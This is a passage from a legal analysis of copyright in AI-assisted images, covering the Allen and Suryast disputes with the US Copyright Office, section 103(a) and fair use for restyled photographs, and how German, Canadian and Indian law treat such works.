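The Office then refused the application because Allen would not disclaim the Midjourney image, and affirmed the refusal twice. He sued Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, in federal court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. Law360 reports that in April 2025 he hired the lawyer already challenging the human-author rule for Stephen Thaler. On 25 August 2025, Allen moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The government opposed his motion and filed its own on 16 January 2026. The case is before Judge William J. Martinez, and both sides had finished their briefs by May.

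Allen and the U.S. Copyright Office partly address different questions. Allen devotes much of his motion to originality, arguing that a picture good enough to win a state competition cannot be less original than a phone directory. The Office replies that it never called the picture unoriginal. It asked who was responsible for the originality and concluded that it was mostly Midjourney. The Office has the stronger argument here, because the prize shows that the judges liked the picture but doesn't show who decided details such as how the dresses would fall.

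Allen also says that the Office invented its test by turning a 1965 remark by the Register into law. The Register had asked whether the traditional elements of authorship in a computer-made work were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". The Office responds that the remark only restated older principles, and that *Sarony* and *Reid* lead to the same result. Allen's complaint has some merit, because neither case required an author to execute every expressive element. But he would still have to win under a different test, and his own evidence makes that difficult.

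The judge may consider only the record that the Office had when it decided, and the prompts are not in it. Under the test that Samuelson and her colleagues propose, Allen would have to show specific instructions and match them to the picture, which he cannot now do. In the general description he gave, he did not claim to have specified the number of figures, the colours of their dresses or the placement of the lights. An applicant who had disclosed 624 detailed prompts would have provided a much better test of the Office's rule.

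The disclaimer is a second obstacle. Allen may be right that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions, and the examiner agreed that his Photoshop work added new authorship. But if only some of the picture is his, the Office can require him to exclude the rest. To register the whole picture without a disclaimer, he has to persuade the judge that he authored nearly everything Midjourney generated. The government points out that his motion barely discusses the disclaimer, and it asks the judge to treat the omission as a concession.

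PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* quotes Allen as saying that the refusal left him with "no recourse" against people who are stealing his work. A limited registration would have given him recourse only against people who copied his Photoshop edits.

### The *Suryast* lawsuit

Sahni's company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, sued the Office in Los Angeles on 8 May 2026. The complaint concerns control and begins with the photograph. Sahni says that by taking it he supplied the "baseline creative elements", including the buildings, the sunset, the large area of sky and "the relative location of each of these features". He then chose the style of *The Starry Night*, with its palette and broad, curved strokes, and used the RAGHAV app to add it while keeping the baseline elements.

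IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen. Sahni used software to transform a picture of his own, while Allen started with only words and received an entirely new picture. Copyright Lately, quoted by PetaPixel, finds Sahni's suit "doctrinally more interesting" than Thaler's because Sahni claims to be the author himself.

Sahni has a further advantage because RAGHAV should produce the same *Suryast* from the same inputs each time. The government's best evidence against Allen is that one prompt can produce twelve different pitchers. The Copyright Office could not easily argue that Sahni also left the result to chance.

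But being able to repeat a result does not mean that Sahni decided what it would be. He chose where the roof would be, but the complaint does not explain how he chose the direction of any stroke across the sky. Under Gervais's test, the photograph caused the layout and the app caused the strokes. Ginsburg and Budiardjo would probably find that he conceived and executed the photograph but had only a general idea for the rest.

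The baseline elements he lists also differ in how much they help his claim. Including buildings and a sunset in the picture is an idea. Their relative location within the frame is much closer to expression, which makes it the strongest item on his list. The palette and broad strokes help him least because they are van Gogh's.

Much could depend on whether the court treats the photograph as a prompt or as an expressive input. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026) says Sahni used it "to prompt the AI tool". If the photograph is a prompt, the Office can argue that Sahni used it only to tell the app what to depict. The 2025 report classes human-made pictures as expressive inputs, and that category fits better because Sahni's composition is arguably still visible in the finished image, whereas a prompt is a description that doesn't appear in the output.

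In 2023, the Copyright Office's Review Board rejected Sahni's argument that RAGHAV was an assistive tool like a camera, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of SURYAST*. The government's reasoning against Allen would also support that refusal. The government could argue that "my sunset as van Gogh would have painted it" is an instruction to a commissioned artist, and cite *S.O.S. v. Payday*, which binds the California court. Sahni can cite the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Enterprise Management v. Construx*, under which a certificate for a derivative work also covers the owner's earlier material inside it. That would help him claim the photograph's composition through *Suryast* instead of registering the photograph separately, as the Board suggested.

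Sahni has a good argument for copyright in part of the picture, but a poor one for copyright in all of it. His position is stronger than Allen's mainly because it depends less on control over the model.

### What a judge can order

Both men sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judge does not start afresh and decide who made the picture. The question is whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the material it had. The Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Colorado court, lists the main ways an agency can fail:

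- It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence or is implausible.
- It did not consider the relevant factors.
- It made a clear error of judgment.

The judge presumes that the decision is valid and must accept the U.S. Copyright Office's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if he would have weighed the evidence differently. He decides for himself what the statute means. The hard part is separating questions of fact from questions of law. Whether prompting can ever amount to authorship is a question of law, while whether Midjourney followed Allen's prompts is a question of fact. Whether Allen had enough control is a question of both, and the Office wants deference on it, describing it as the application of a settled standard.

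Sahni's complaint uses this structure. According to IP & Media Law Updates, he argues that the Office promises to consider each case on its facts but in practice refuses registration whenever AI affects the expressive elements. He needs to show only that the Board applied a blanket rule to *Suryast*, not that the work deserves copyright. The charge is not entirely fair, since the government can point out that the Board discussed his photograph, his chosen style and his setting one by one. He could more effectively attack the Board's claim that the app controlled where the sun and the building appeared, which seems to contradict the evidence on how style transfer works.

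In his complaint, Allen asked the court to order the Office to register his picture. He no longer seems to request this in his motion, and the government says the court lacks the power to order it. The government cites *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that the trial court could not compel registration, and a later New York case in which the judge knew of no authority for such an order. Courts usually send the application back instead. In *Atari Games v. Oman* (1992), a dispute over the video game *Breakout*, the D.C. Circuit returned the matter to the Register a second time for "renewed consideration".

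If Allen won, the next step would depend on the judge's reasons. If the judge held that the Office had misread the statute and that prompting can make a person an author, the Office would have to apply that ruling to Allen's picture. It might still find that he had not shown enough control, especially without his prompts. If the judge found only that the Office had explained its refusal badly, the Office could refuse again with better reasons.

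Sahni could gain more if the Office reviewed his application again. Since refusing it, the Office has published its rule on perceptible starting images. It could now offer to register his composition if he disclaimed the brushwork, which would give him much less than he asked for.

Ladhani complains that the Office gives creators no guiding framework for assessing human authorship. Sending a case back for a more careful examination of one sunset image would not provide one either.

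A lawsuit against someone who copied the picture would raise the question more directly, because the court would have to decide whether the claimant has a copyright and what it covers. Both sides could present new evidence, including prompts and discarded versions. The court might still give weight to the Office's view. In *Varsity Brands v. Star Athletica* (2015), the Sixth Circuit appeals court faulted a trial judge for giving too little deference to the Office's registration decisions, although that was before the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Allen says that people are copying his picture, and he could sue one of them despite the refusal, but he would then have to reveal his prompts.

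## What if the starting image belongs to someone else?

Ankit Sahni has some claim to the composition of *Suryast* because he took the photograph it was made from. A stranger who downloaded that photograph and ran it through the same app with the same settings should get the same picture. The framing and the position of the sun would still be Sahni's work, and the stranger would own no copyright in the output. If the stranger then painted a flock of birds across the sky, he might not own the copyright in the birds either.

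Two provisions of the Copyright Act lead to that result. Section 106(2) gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to "prepare derivative works based upon the copyrighted work", so anyone who adapts the owner's picture without permission infringes unless an exception applies. When a work uses copyrighted material, section 103(a) denies copyright to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully". Courts have had to decide when a use is unlawful and how much of a picture counts as the "part" that uses the borrowed material.

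### A source in the public domain

Section 103(a) applies only to older material "in which copyright subsists", so it does not affect someone who starts from a public-domain picture. Her result can still be a derivative work, according to the House committee's notes in the U.S. Code. She needs no permission, and she owns whatever she paints or creatively arranges. But she gains no control over the source, so anyone else can run the same picture through the same model and sell a nearly identical output.

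She does need to check exactly what she uploaded. A modern engraving of an old painting may have its own copyright, as the mezzotints in *Alfred Bell* did. Copyright also ends at different times in different countries. McFarlin notes in *Infringing Uses, Not Works* that the *Lord of the Rings* copyrights apparently expired in New Zealand on 1 January 2024, while the American ones will probably last until 2046, 2049 and 2050. So a source that is free to use in one country may need a licence in another.

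### A licensed source

If a photographer lets someone adapt her picture, the adaptation is lawful and the adapter owns the copyright in what he adds. The court held in *Schrock* that he does not need separate permission to claim that copyright. The contract may still give it to the photographer. She keeps the copyright in her photograph, including any of its expression that appears in the output.

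Under that division, an adapter who uses an image model can end up with no copyright in the result. Suppose a magazine pays for permission to restyle a portrait photograph and prints the output without editing it. The photographer owns the only human expression in the picture. Unless the magazine bought an exclusive licence, it cannot sue a rival that copies the output.

A licence may also cover less than the user assumes. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince as a reference for an illustration. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made sixteen versions, and it published one. In 2016, after Prince died, the magazine's publisher paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put a different version, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a tribute issue. Goldsmith objected, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. McFarlin explains that courts treat a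 licence as a defence, so the user has to prove that it exists and covers the particular use. Permission to make one illustration would not normally cover posters sold thirty years later.

In *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong*, Silbey and Subotnik argue that the Court confused using a photograph as a reference with preparing a derivative work. An illustrator who looks at a photograph to see how a collar folds may copy nothing the photographer owns. Image-to-image generation can resemble either activity. The software adapts the photograph at a low strength setting, but at a high one it may take little more from it than a rough layout.

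Permission to use the starting image does not cover other people's material that the model introduces. McFarlin discusses an example in which Midjourney reportedly produced a picture of Iron Man from the prompt "popular movie screencap". A user with a valid licence for a street photograph could still get an output that includes a Marvel character.

### An unlicensed source

After seeing *Rocky III* in 1982, a lawyer named Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth film, using Sylvester Stallone's characters without permission. He took it to MGM, whose president, by Anderson's account, promised "big money, big bucks" if the studio used it. Stallone wrote his own script, in which Rocky fights a Russian, and Anderson sued after the film came out.

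In *Anderson v. Stallone*, Judge Keller (1989) dismissed Anderson's copyright claim over his outline for a Rocky film. Anderson had taken Rocky, Adrian, Apollo Creed and the other characters "lock, stock, and barrel", so his outline infringed Stallone's right to adapt the earlier films. Keller held that copyright protected no part of the outline because the borrowed characters appeared throughout. Even if Anderson could have sued strangers over the material he invented, section 106(2) would have stopped him from suing Stallone. Keller also found that Stallone's film was not substantially similar to the outline, so the claim would have failed anyway. He let Anderson's main contract claims continue. Someone who restyles a photograph without permission might likewise have a contract claim if the photographer later agrees to pay for the result.

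In 1993 Ferdinand Pickett built a guitar in the shape of the unpronounceable symbol that Prince used as his name. Prince began performing with a similar guitar, and Pickett sued him. According to Quimbee's *Pickett v. Prince*, Pickett accepted that he had copied the symbol unlawfully but claimed copyright in the original elements he had added.

Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in 2000, ruled against Pickett. LexPlug's *Ferdinand Pickett, Cross-Appellee v. Prince* summarizes the rule: someone who makes a derivative work without the owner's permission cannot copyright it. Posner worried about endless lawsuits and, as in *Gracen*, about proving who had copied whom. If every unauthorized guitar had its own copyright, the makers could all sue one another. The same difficulty could easily arise with image models if a hundred people restyle the same press photograph, because their outputs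 will all resemble the photograph and therefore each other.

In *Pickett v. Prince* (Northern District of Illinois, 1999), a trial judge had dismissed Prince's own infringement claims as too late. Pickett argued that this dismissal prevented Prince from disputing the guitar's copyright, but he lost. This suggests that an owner who has waited too long to sue can still use the lack of permission as a defence.

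An owner who sues in time can ask for money, an injunction and even the destruction of copies. Demetrious Polychron wrote an unauthorized *Lord of the Rings* sequel and then sued Amazon, claiming that its licensed television series had copied his book. The court quickly dismissed his suit, and the Tolkien estate sued him. In December 2023 a California judge ordered him to destroy every copy of his book. McFarlin considers the order too broad, because some uses, such as keeping a copy for private enjoyment, might not infringe.

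### How far does the loss of protection spread?

In *Anderson*, Keller relied on a passage from the House committee that he admitted was "muddled". The committee wrote that section 103(a) still protects any parts of a work that do not use the older one. In its examples, an unauthorized translation of a novel gets no copyright at all, but the owner of a poetry anthology can sue someone who copies the whole anthology, even if she had no right to publish one of the poems.

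Keller concluded that only compilations can keep partial protection, because a derivative work uses the older work throughout. He found support in the *Nimmer* treatise and in remarks by two appeals courts. One of them, the Second Circuit, had assumed that an illustration used without permission would "tend to pervade" any work derived from it.

That is accurate for a translation, because every sentence follows one in the novel. It is less convincing as a rule for all derivative works. Section 103(a) applies the same words about "any part" to derivative works and compilations. If the translator adds a twenty-page essay about the novelist's childhood, the essay need not use any of the novel's expression. It makes more sense to examine each part of the work and ask whether it contains borrowed expression.

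Samuelson and Silbey (2025), in *Preventing Unjust Enrichment and Copyright Opportunism*, also favour a narrow reading. They argue that Congress wanted both to stop infringers from profiting and to protect what later authors contribute. Denying copyright too readily can give the owner of the older work a windfall. For example, if a painter adds an elaborate garden to a restyled photograph and has no copyright in any of it, the photographer could print the garden without paying the painter.

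The court's choice of reading makes no difference for an unedited output, because the model's additions have no human author and so the user has no copyright to lose. The choice matters when somebody adds work by hand. Suppose our artist had started with another person's photograph of a woman and repainted the eyes. Her brushstrokes would be new, but if she followed the shape and expression of the photographed eyes, that part of the portrait would still use the photographer's material. If she had instead painted a moth on the empty wall behind the woman, she could more plausibly argue that the moth used none of that material.

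### An unlicensed source and a fair use

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Section 107 lists four factors for judges to consider: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Jaime Keeling wrote *Point Break Live!*, a stage parody of a film in which Keanu Reeves plays an FBI agent chasing surfers who rob banks. She used the film's plot and selected dialogue without permission. She replaced the giant waves with squirt guns and moved a dangerous swimming pool scene to a children's paddling pool. At each performance, a random audience member played Reeves's role from cue cards, as a joke about his supposedly stiff acting.

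Eve Hars's company staged the play for two months under a contract with Keeling. Hars then decided that Keeling had no rights in the play, and the company kept staging it for four years without paying Keeling. A jury found that the parody was a fair use of the film and awarded Keeling $250,000.

On appeal, Hars argued that fair use could be a "shield" against the film's owner but not a "sword" against a third party. Writing for the Second Circuit in *Keeling v. Hars*, Judge Cabranes (2015) rejected this argument because section 103(a) withholds copyright from unlawful uses, and a fair use is lawful even if the owner never agreed to it. The House committee had said so explicitly. Fair use made Keeling's play lawful, but her copyright came from her own originality.

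Her copyright covered how she had chosen and arranged the jokes and staging, but not individual devices such as squirt guns or cue cards, or anything she took from the film. Hars also argued that the film pervaded the script. Cabranes doubted that this objection applied, and held that using a large part of the film did not rule out fair use or originality. So if a use is fair, the later author can keep her copyright even when the source runs through the whole work.

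Posner insisted on permission in *Pickett*, which is hard to reconcile with this. But Pickett had accepted that his copying was unlawful, so his case did not test a lawful use without permission. Cabranes' reading fits the statute better, because section 103(a) says "unlawfully" and does not mention consent.

*Keeling* is less useful to someone who leaves most of the work to a model. Suppose he uploads a politician's flattering campaign photograph and asks for a grotesque version that mocks it. That may well be a fair use, which would protect him if the photographer sued. But because the model drew the caricature, he cannot stop others from copying it unless he edits or arranges it creatively.

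### Restyling a photograph after *Warhol*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) greatly weakens the common argument that restyling a photograph makes the use fair. The Court considered only the use of Warhol's *Orange Prince* on a 2016 magazine cover, and only the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. Goldsmith licensed her photographs to magazines, and the Foundation had licensed *Orange Prince* to a magazine for a story about Prince. The two pictures served much the same commercial purpose, and Warhol's distinctive style was not enough to tip the factor in the Foundation's favour.

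The Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make or sell the original pictures. Justice Gorsuch, who had written *Meshwerks* as an appeals judge, suggested that showing the Prince image in a museum or in a book about twentieth-century art might be fair. Justice Sotomayor said that selling Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans to collectors was probably fair, but that licensing them to a rival soup company probably would not be.

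Someone who restyles a photograph therefore has to justify each use of the result. A teacher has a good claim to fair use when showing students a press photograph turned into an oil painting to explain how image models work. If a newspaper prints the same output instead of paying for the photograph, it competes directly with the photographer. The newspaper would struggle to persuade a court that the prompt "oil painting" justified its use, because Warhol's silkscreening did not justify a magazine cover.

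This approach is awkward to combine with section 103(a). One use of a work can be fair and another unfair, but a copyright that came and went with each use would be unworkable. The Supreme Court did not discuss the problem, although Samuelson and Silbey note in an earlier abstract that Goldsmith had claimed the Foundation owned no copyright in Warhol's versions.

One solution McFarlin considers is that a court could cancel the later artist's copyright as soon as anyone with rights in the work uses it unlawfully. The Foundation would then lose its copyright in *Orange Prince* because of one magazine cover, 32 years after Warhol made the picture. McFarlin prefers to ask what the artist intended when making the work. An artist who meant to compete unfairly with the original would get no copyright in any part that the original pervades, but one who honestly planned a lawful use would keep the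 copyright despite a later infringement.

McFarlin's solution is more practical, but the statute refers to unlawful use and does not mention intent. Under that solution, someone who sincerely misunderstood fair use might keep a copyright in a picture that infringed from the start. Samuelson and Silbey would probably accept that in a close case, since they want courts to avoid unfair results for people who acted in good faith.

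### A tattoo traced from a photograph

Fair use matters only if the new picture would otherwise infringe. The owner first has to show that the two pictures are substantially similar in their protected expression, and proof that the user worked directly from the owner's photograph is not enough.

The Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) shows how much can depend on this requirement. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. Sedlik chose Davis's clothes, controlled the lighting and arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, tattooed the image on a friend's arm as a gift. She traced the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and shaded the tattoo freehand. The process resembles outline conditioning, in which a model follows extracted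 contours and supplies new shading.

The jury looked at the friend's arm in person and decided that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. It reached the same conclusion about the traced sketch and four social media posts. Four more posts showed the photograph beside the unfinished tattoo. Von Drachenberg accepted that these were similar, but the jury found them fair use.

In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner must pass two tests of similarity. The extrinsic test compares the works objectively after setting aside unprotected elements. The intrinsic test depends on how similar their expression seems to an ordinary observer. On 2 January 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the verdict on the intrinsic test alone. The trial judge had inferred that the jury thought Von Drachenberg copied only unprotected elements. Sedlik's expression includes the lighting and the arrangement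 of the fingers, but not Davis's face. The verdict is surprising because the two pictures have much the same expression and lighting in the comparison that illustrates PetaPixel's *Rare Full Court Rehearing Granted in Copyright Case* (2026).

Two of the three judges criticized the law they had applied. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit’s Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports Judge Johnstone's complaint that the test treats the two sides unequally. A losing defendant can often appeal on the extrinsic test, but an owner has almost no way to challenge a jury's finding that the works are not intrinsically similar. Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and vacated the panel's opinion. The opinion is no longer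 precedent, though vacating it did not overturn the jury's verdict.

The similarity requirement does not depend on that opinion. The New York judge who in July 2026 dismissed a freelance artist's claims over AI-generated book covers also relied on the requirement. It affects the later artist's own copyright too because, as Keller noted in *Anderson*, the Ninth Circuit treats a work as derivative only if it would infringe when made without permission. If Von Drachenberg's tattoo is not substantially similar to the photograph, section 103(a) is no reason to deny her copyright in the shading.

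### One photograph at two strengths

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of an empty railway platform from a footbridge on a foggy evening. She frames it so that the rails curve away to the upper left and a single lamp lights a bench. A designer downloads the photograph without her permission and runs it through Stable Diffusion twice, at strengths of 0.3 and 0.75, with the prompt "oil painting, winter evening". He then paints a girl with a suitcase into each output by hand and sells prints of both.

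At 0.3, the model changes the fine texture but keeps the curve of the rails, the lamp, the bench and most of the light. These reflect the photographer's choices of viewpoint, framing and timing, so the designer very likely infringes her copyright. The painted girl is not a defense, because he still copied the rest. Fair use is also unlikely to protect him, since his prints compete with hers and do not comment on her photograph.

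His claim to the girl is uncertain. Under Keller's reading, he has no copyright in any part of the picture. If a court examines each part separately, he could hold copyright in her, because he invented her face, coat and posture and painted over whatever was there before. He would have a much weaker claim to the way she sits in the lamplight, because the lamp and the bench come from the photograph.

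He could reduce the risk by painting the girl in a separate file before adding her to the scene. The painting would then be its own work, with a copyright that existed before the combined picture. Section 103(a) might deny protection to the combined picture, but it should not remove the copyright in a painting that uses nothing from the photographer's work.

Suppose that at 0.75 the platform has become a canal path and the lamp a pale gap in some trees. A light curve still runs to the upper left, with a dark mass below it. Many pictures have that layout, so the designer has probably taken only an idea. If so, the output would not infringe, and he would own the copyright in the girl and possibly in a creative arrangement of her with other elements he had placed, but nobody would own the copyright in the canal. Another seed with the same strength might have produced a recognizable bench under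 a lamp, so a court would have to compare the actual pictures.

The photographer might still object that he copied her whole photograph when he loaded it into the software. That copy may be a separate infringement, with its own fair-use question, but it should not defeat his copyright in the girl. Section 103(a) concerns the parts of a work that contain the borrowed material, and the finished canal scene contains none of the photographer's protected expression.

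The designer's position at each strength also depends on the status of the photograph:

| Photograph | Version at 0.3 | Version at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | No infringement; he owns the girl | The same |
| Licensed for these prints | No infringement; he owns the girl unless the contract says otherwise; the photographer keeps the composition | He owns the girl unless the contract says otherwise; the output itself probably needed no licence |
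| Unlicensed, and not a fair use | Infringement; his claim to the girl is doubtful | Probably no infringement in the output; he owns the girl |
| Unlicensed, but a fair use | No infringement; he owns the girl; the photographer keeps the composition | He owns the girl; the output itself probably did not need the exception |

When someone starts with another person's image, a high strength makes him less likely to infringe and more likely to own what he paints, because less of that image remains in the output. But an artist who starts with her own drawing loses protection as her lines disappear.

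## How do other countries answer?

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, our artist can claim protection in each member country under that country's own law, without registering. If a calendar publisher in Munich copies her portrait, a German court will decide who owns the drawn cheek and the window light, and the U.S. Copyright Office's view will not bind it.

Most foreign decisions on AI pictures concern people who only typed prompts, but two disputes are closer to her case. In Germany, a photographer sued over a picture that someone made from her photograph by image-to-image generation. In Canada, the legal clinic CIPPIC is trying to cancel the copyright registration that Ankit Sahni obtained there for *Suryast* before the US Copyright Office refused to register it.

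### Free and creative choices in Germany and the EU

Throughout the European Union, a picture has copyright if it is the author's own intellectual creation. According to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, this means the picture must reflect the author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical needs or fixed rules do not count.

A former business partner of a German photographer who specialized in dogs diving for toys uploaded one of her edited photographs to an AI system and generated a new picture of a diving dog in an almost comic style. According to heise online's *AI images in copyright law* (2026), the regional court in Düsseldorf refused her request for an urgent injunction because it considered the new picture a permissible free adaptation. On 2 April 2026, the Higher Regional Court also ruled against her, for a different reason.

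The appeal judges held that only a picture that is itself a copyright work can be a free adaptation. The partner therefore had to show he had made his own creative decisions. He did not explain what he had decided or which prompts he had used, even after the court told him he needed to, so he lost that defence.

He won anyway because he had copied nothing that the photographer's copyright protected. German courts used to compare the overall impression of two pictures. The Düsseldorf judges instead looked for the photograph's particular creative elements, following the Court of Justice's recent decision in two furniture disputes, *Mio/konektra*. These elements could include perspective, framing, lighting and sharpness. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* (2026) explains that the partner had taken only the motif of a dog reaching underwater for a red toy. His picture also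 lacked the dynamic quality the photographer had achieved through her choice of exposure and aperture.

An American court would probably reach a similar result for a photograph run through a model at high strength. But the German method doesn't compare two pictures' overall "feel", as American courts tend to do. The German method should therefore help our artist if the calendar publisher flattens her portrait into a line drawing, because a court could still find her contours even though the overall impression would change completely.

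It would help her less if the model had already redrawn them. According to DLA Piper's *Can AI generated content infringe pre existing copyright works* (2026), it is uncertain whether an output infringes the right of reproduction when nobody can recognize any part of the original in it. That limit is much like the U.S. Copyright Office's requirement that a starting image be perceptible in the output.

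The Düsseldorf court did not have to decide what the photographer would have owned if she had generated the comic dog herself. The closest German case on whether an AI user can claim copyright in the output involves no starting image. It began when two acquaintances in Munich disagreed about whether AI pictures could have copyright. One made three logos with an AI system and warned the other that he would sue him for using them, and the other then put them on his website.

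The logos' maker lost in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a judgment of the city's local court. The court suspected that the two men were litigating partly out of academic interest, but it accepted that they also had a real dispute. It then examined the prompts for each logo:

- For a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, the claimant had written two lines asking for something simple but unusual. The court found no creative decision in them.
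- For an envelope in front of a columned building, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of it asked for general qualities such as "modern" and "minimal", and it let the model choose among several kinds of shape and add colours it thought suitable.
- For a handshake combined with a bell, he had picked one of four candidates and then asked for changes, including different skin colours, a more feminine hand and a more artistic bell. The court regarded these as technical corrections or as open-ended requests that left the design to the model.

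AG München held that a user's creative elements must dominate the output so strongly that the whole counts as the user's own creation. It compared the claimant's long prompt to a written commission for a human designer, a comparison the U.S. Copyright Office also makes. Neither the claimant's effort nor his paid subscription to the AI service helped his case.

*Requirements for Copyright Protection for AI-generated Content* (2026), from the German law firm TCI Law, infers from this judgment that a picture made by altering the user's own uploaded photograph should have copyright "without further ado". That is probably true of a lightly altered photograph, since the photographer's choices would still dominate it. It is too optimistic about our artist's portrait, where the model supplied the skin, the light and the room. She can still stop people copying her contours, because she already has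 copyright in the drawing.

A user might also gain control through settings. The Munich court mentioned individual presets for "programming" the process, possibly combined with selection from the results. TCI Law points out that few users would qualify if "programming" means helping to build the AI system. D Young & Co takes the term to include the settings and prompts a user chooses for a particular picture, and advises users to document them. Picking a favourite is not enough on either reading, although heise online reports that the Düsseldorf judges would give credit for a deliberate, creative selection from many intermediate results.

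Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* (2026) compares the logos with Gerhard Richter's window of 11,263 coloured glass squares in Cologne Cathedral. Richter chose 72 colours to match the medieval windows and set rules for mirroring the pattern, and a computer program calculated the arrangement. When chance produced shapes that looked like numbers or faces, he changed them by hand. A Cologne appeal court treated the window as a protected work in 2025, but nobody in that case disputed the point, so the ruling is weak support for protecting computer-aided works in general.

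The comparison is still useful. A glass square has few visible features besides its colour and position, so someone who controls both controls nearly everything a visitor sees. Our artist's drawing sets the position of a cheek, but the model generates its pores and shadows.

### Skill and judgment in Canada

Canadian copyright requires an author to use skill and judgment in more than a purely mechanical way. Sahni says he did so when he made *Suryast*. His Canadian registration, dated 1 December 2021, names him and the RAGHAV app as co-authors.

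That registration proves very little, as CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* explains. The Canadian office issues certificates for online applications instantly, without checking who made the work or accepting a copy of it. Courts nevertheless presume that a registered work has copyright and that the registered owner owns it, unless someone proves otherwise. Sahni therefore got a legal advantage similar to that of an American registration without anyone looking at his picture, whereas an American applicant may wait months for an examiner's questions.

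CIPPIC asked the Federal Court in July 2024 to correct the register. It wants a declaration that *Suryast* has no copyright or, failing that, that Sahni is its only author. The second option would give Sahni more credit than he claims, since he swore in May 2025 that it would be neither accurate nor honest to call himself the sole author (*Affidavit of Ankit Sahni*).

His affidavit contains better evidence about the photograph than any discussed in the American decisions. He took it with his phone in 2020, already intending to use it for *Suryast*. He chose *The Starry Night* partly because it also has a sky and buildings, and he considered how its features would merge with those in his photograph. This supports his argument that the photograph was a stage in making *Suryast*, which a photographer who tried an app on an old holiday picture could not argue.

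But Sahni also repeated under oath his statement to the American office that RAGHAV's contribution was distinct from his. CIPPIC points out that Canadian law recognizes joint authors only if their contributions are not distinct. Sahni's account would therefore rule out joint authorship even if an app could be an author.

To show how AI makes decisions, he gave ChatGPT the same instructions several times, including one to show two people holding glasses of champagne. The pictures varied and contained changes he had not requested. This is weak evidence about RAGHAV, because neural style transfer normally produces the same picture from the same inputs. CIPPIC's claim that RAGHAV's process often produces results nobody can reproduce is doubtful for the same reason. If the judge accepts both points, Sahni's position will be weaker because he will seem to have had less control over the picture.

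CIPPIC mainly argues that Sahni contributed only the idea of combining a particular photograph with a particular painting at a certain intensity. It cites a 1933 decision that someone who merely suggests ideas for a work is not a joint author. It also calls *The Starry Night* a commonplace choice, because many style-transfer tutorials use it as an example. By contrast, an engineering firm won copyright in a structural design that it had developed through a long process of trial and error.

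These points are persuasive about the brushwork but don't account for the photograph. CIPPIC compares the RAGHAV app with a Yellow Pages publisher that took subscriber data from Bell Canada and arranged it by standard industry methods. The app also started with material it had not created, but Sahni had created some of it, including the photograph's composition.

A judge could therefore decide that nobody owns the brushwork and that Sahni owns whatever remains of his composition. Neither of CIPPIC's proposed declarations quite fits that result. If the court declares only that *Suryast* has no copyright, a poster company might wrongly think it can copy the composition too, even though the photograph has its own copyright.

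According to CIPPIC's summary of his reply, Sahni wants the court to consider only whether the registrar acted properly in issuing the certificate. He also argues that authors need not be human, because Canadian law already recognizes non-human "makers" of films. That comparison is weak because a company that makes a film is a person in law, able to own property and be sued, and the law does not treat RAGHAV that way.

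Music Publishers Canada (2026) also filed submissions with the court on 15 July, arguing that only a human can be an author and that courts should examine case by case how much skill and judgment a person contributed. That approach would suit image-to-image pictures better than a rule for or against all AI outputs, if the judge considers both the starting image and what the user did with the app.

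### Naming an author by statute in India and Britain

Under a special rule in Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". This rule could give someone copyright in a picture without proof that she determined every detail, but the author must still be a person.

India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in November 2020, also with RAGHAV as co-author. According to Chawla's *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US*, the office later sent Sahni a withdrawal notice and asked him about RAGHAV's legal status. He replied that the office had no power to review its own decision. The office seems to have taken no further action, and CIPPIC noted in June 2025 that the registration was still publicly listed.

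The office has since refused to register a work with an AI system as its author. Stephen Thaler applied in India to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture at the centre of his American lawsuit, and named an AI system called DABUS as author. Thyagarajan (2026), in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that the Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application because Thaler would not change the author's name. Pandit held that DABUS was not a person in law and that Thaler himself had caused the work to be created.

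Pandit also said that an AI-generated work could be original. Thaler therefore apparently came close to registering in India the picture he could not register in the United States, and only needed to accept that he was its author. By that reasoning, Sahni should be able to keep a registration for *Suryast* if he removes RAGHAV as an author.

Whether the ruling helps an ordinary user is less certain. Pandit relied on the fact that Thaler had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs, including photographs he had taken. Our artist gave a drawing and a prompt to a model that other people had built. If those people caused the portrait to be created, the author might be an engineer who has never seen her drawing. That would be odd, since nobody at the software company decided to make this portrait, and the artist is the more natural choice.

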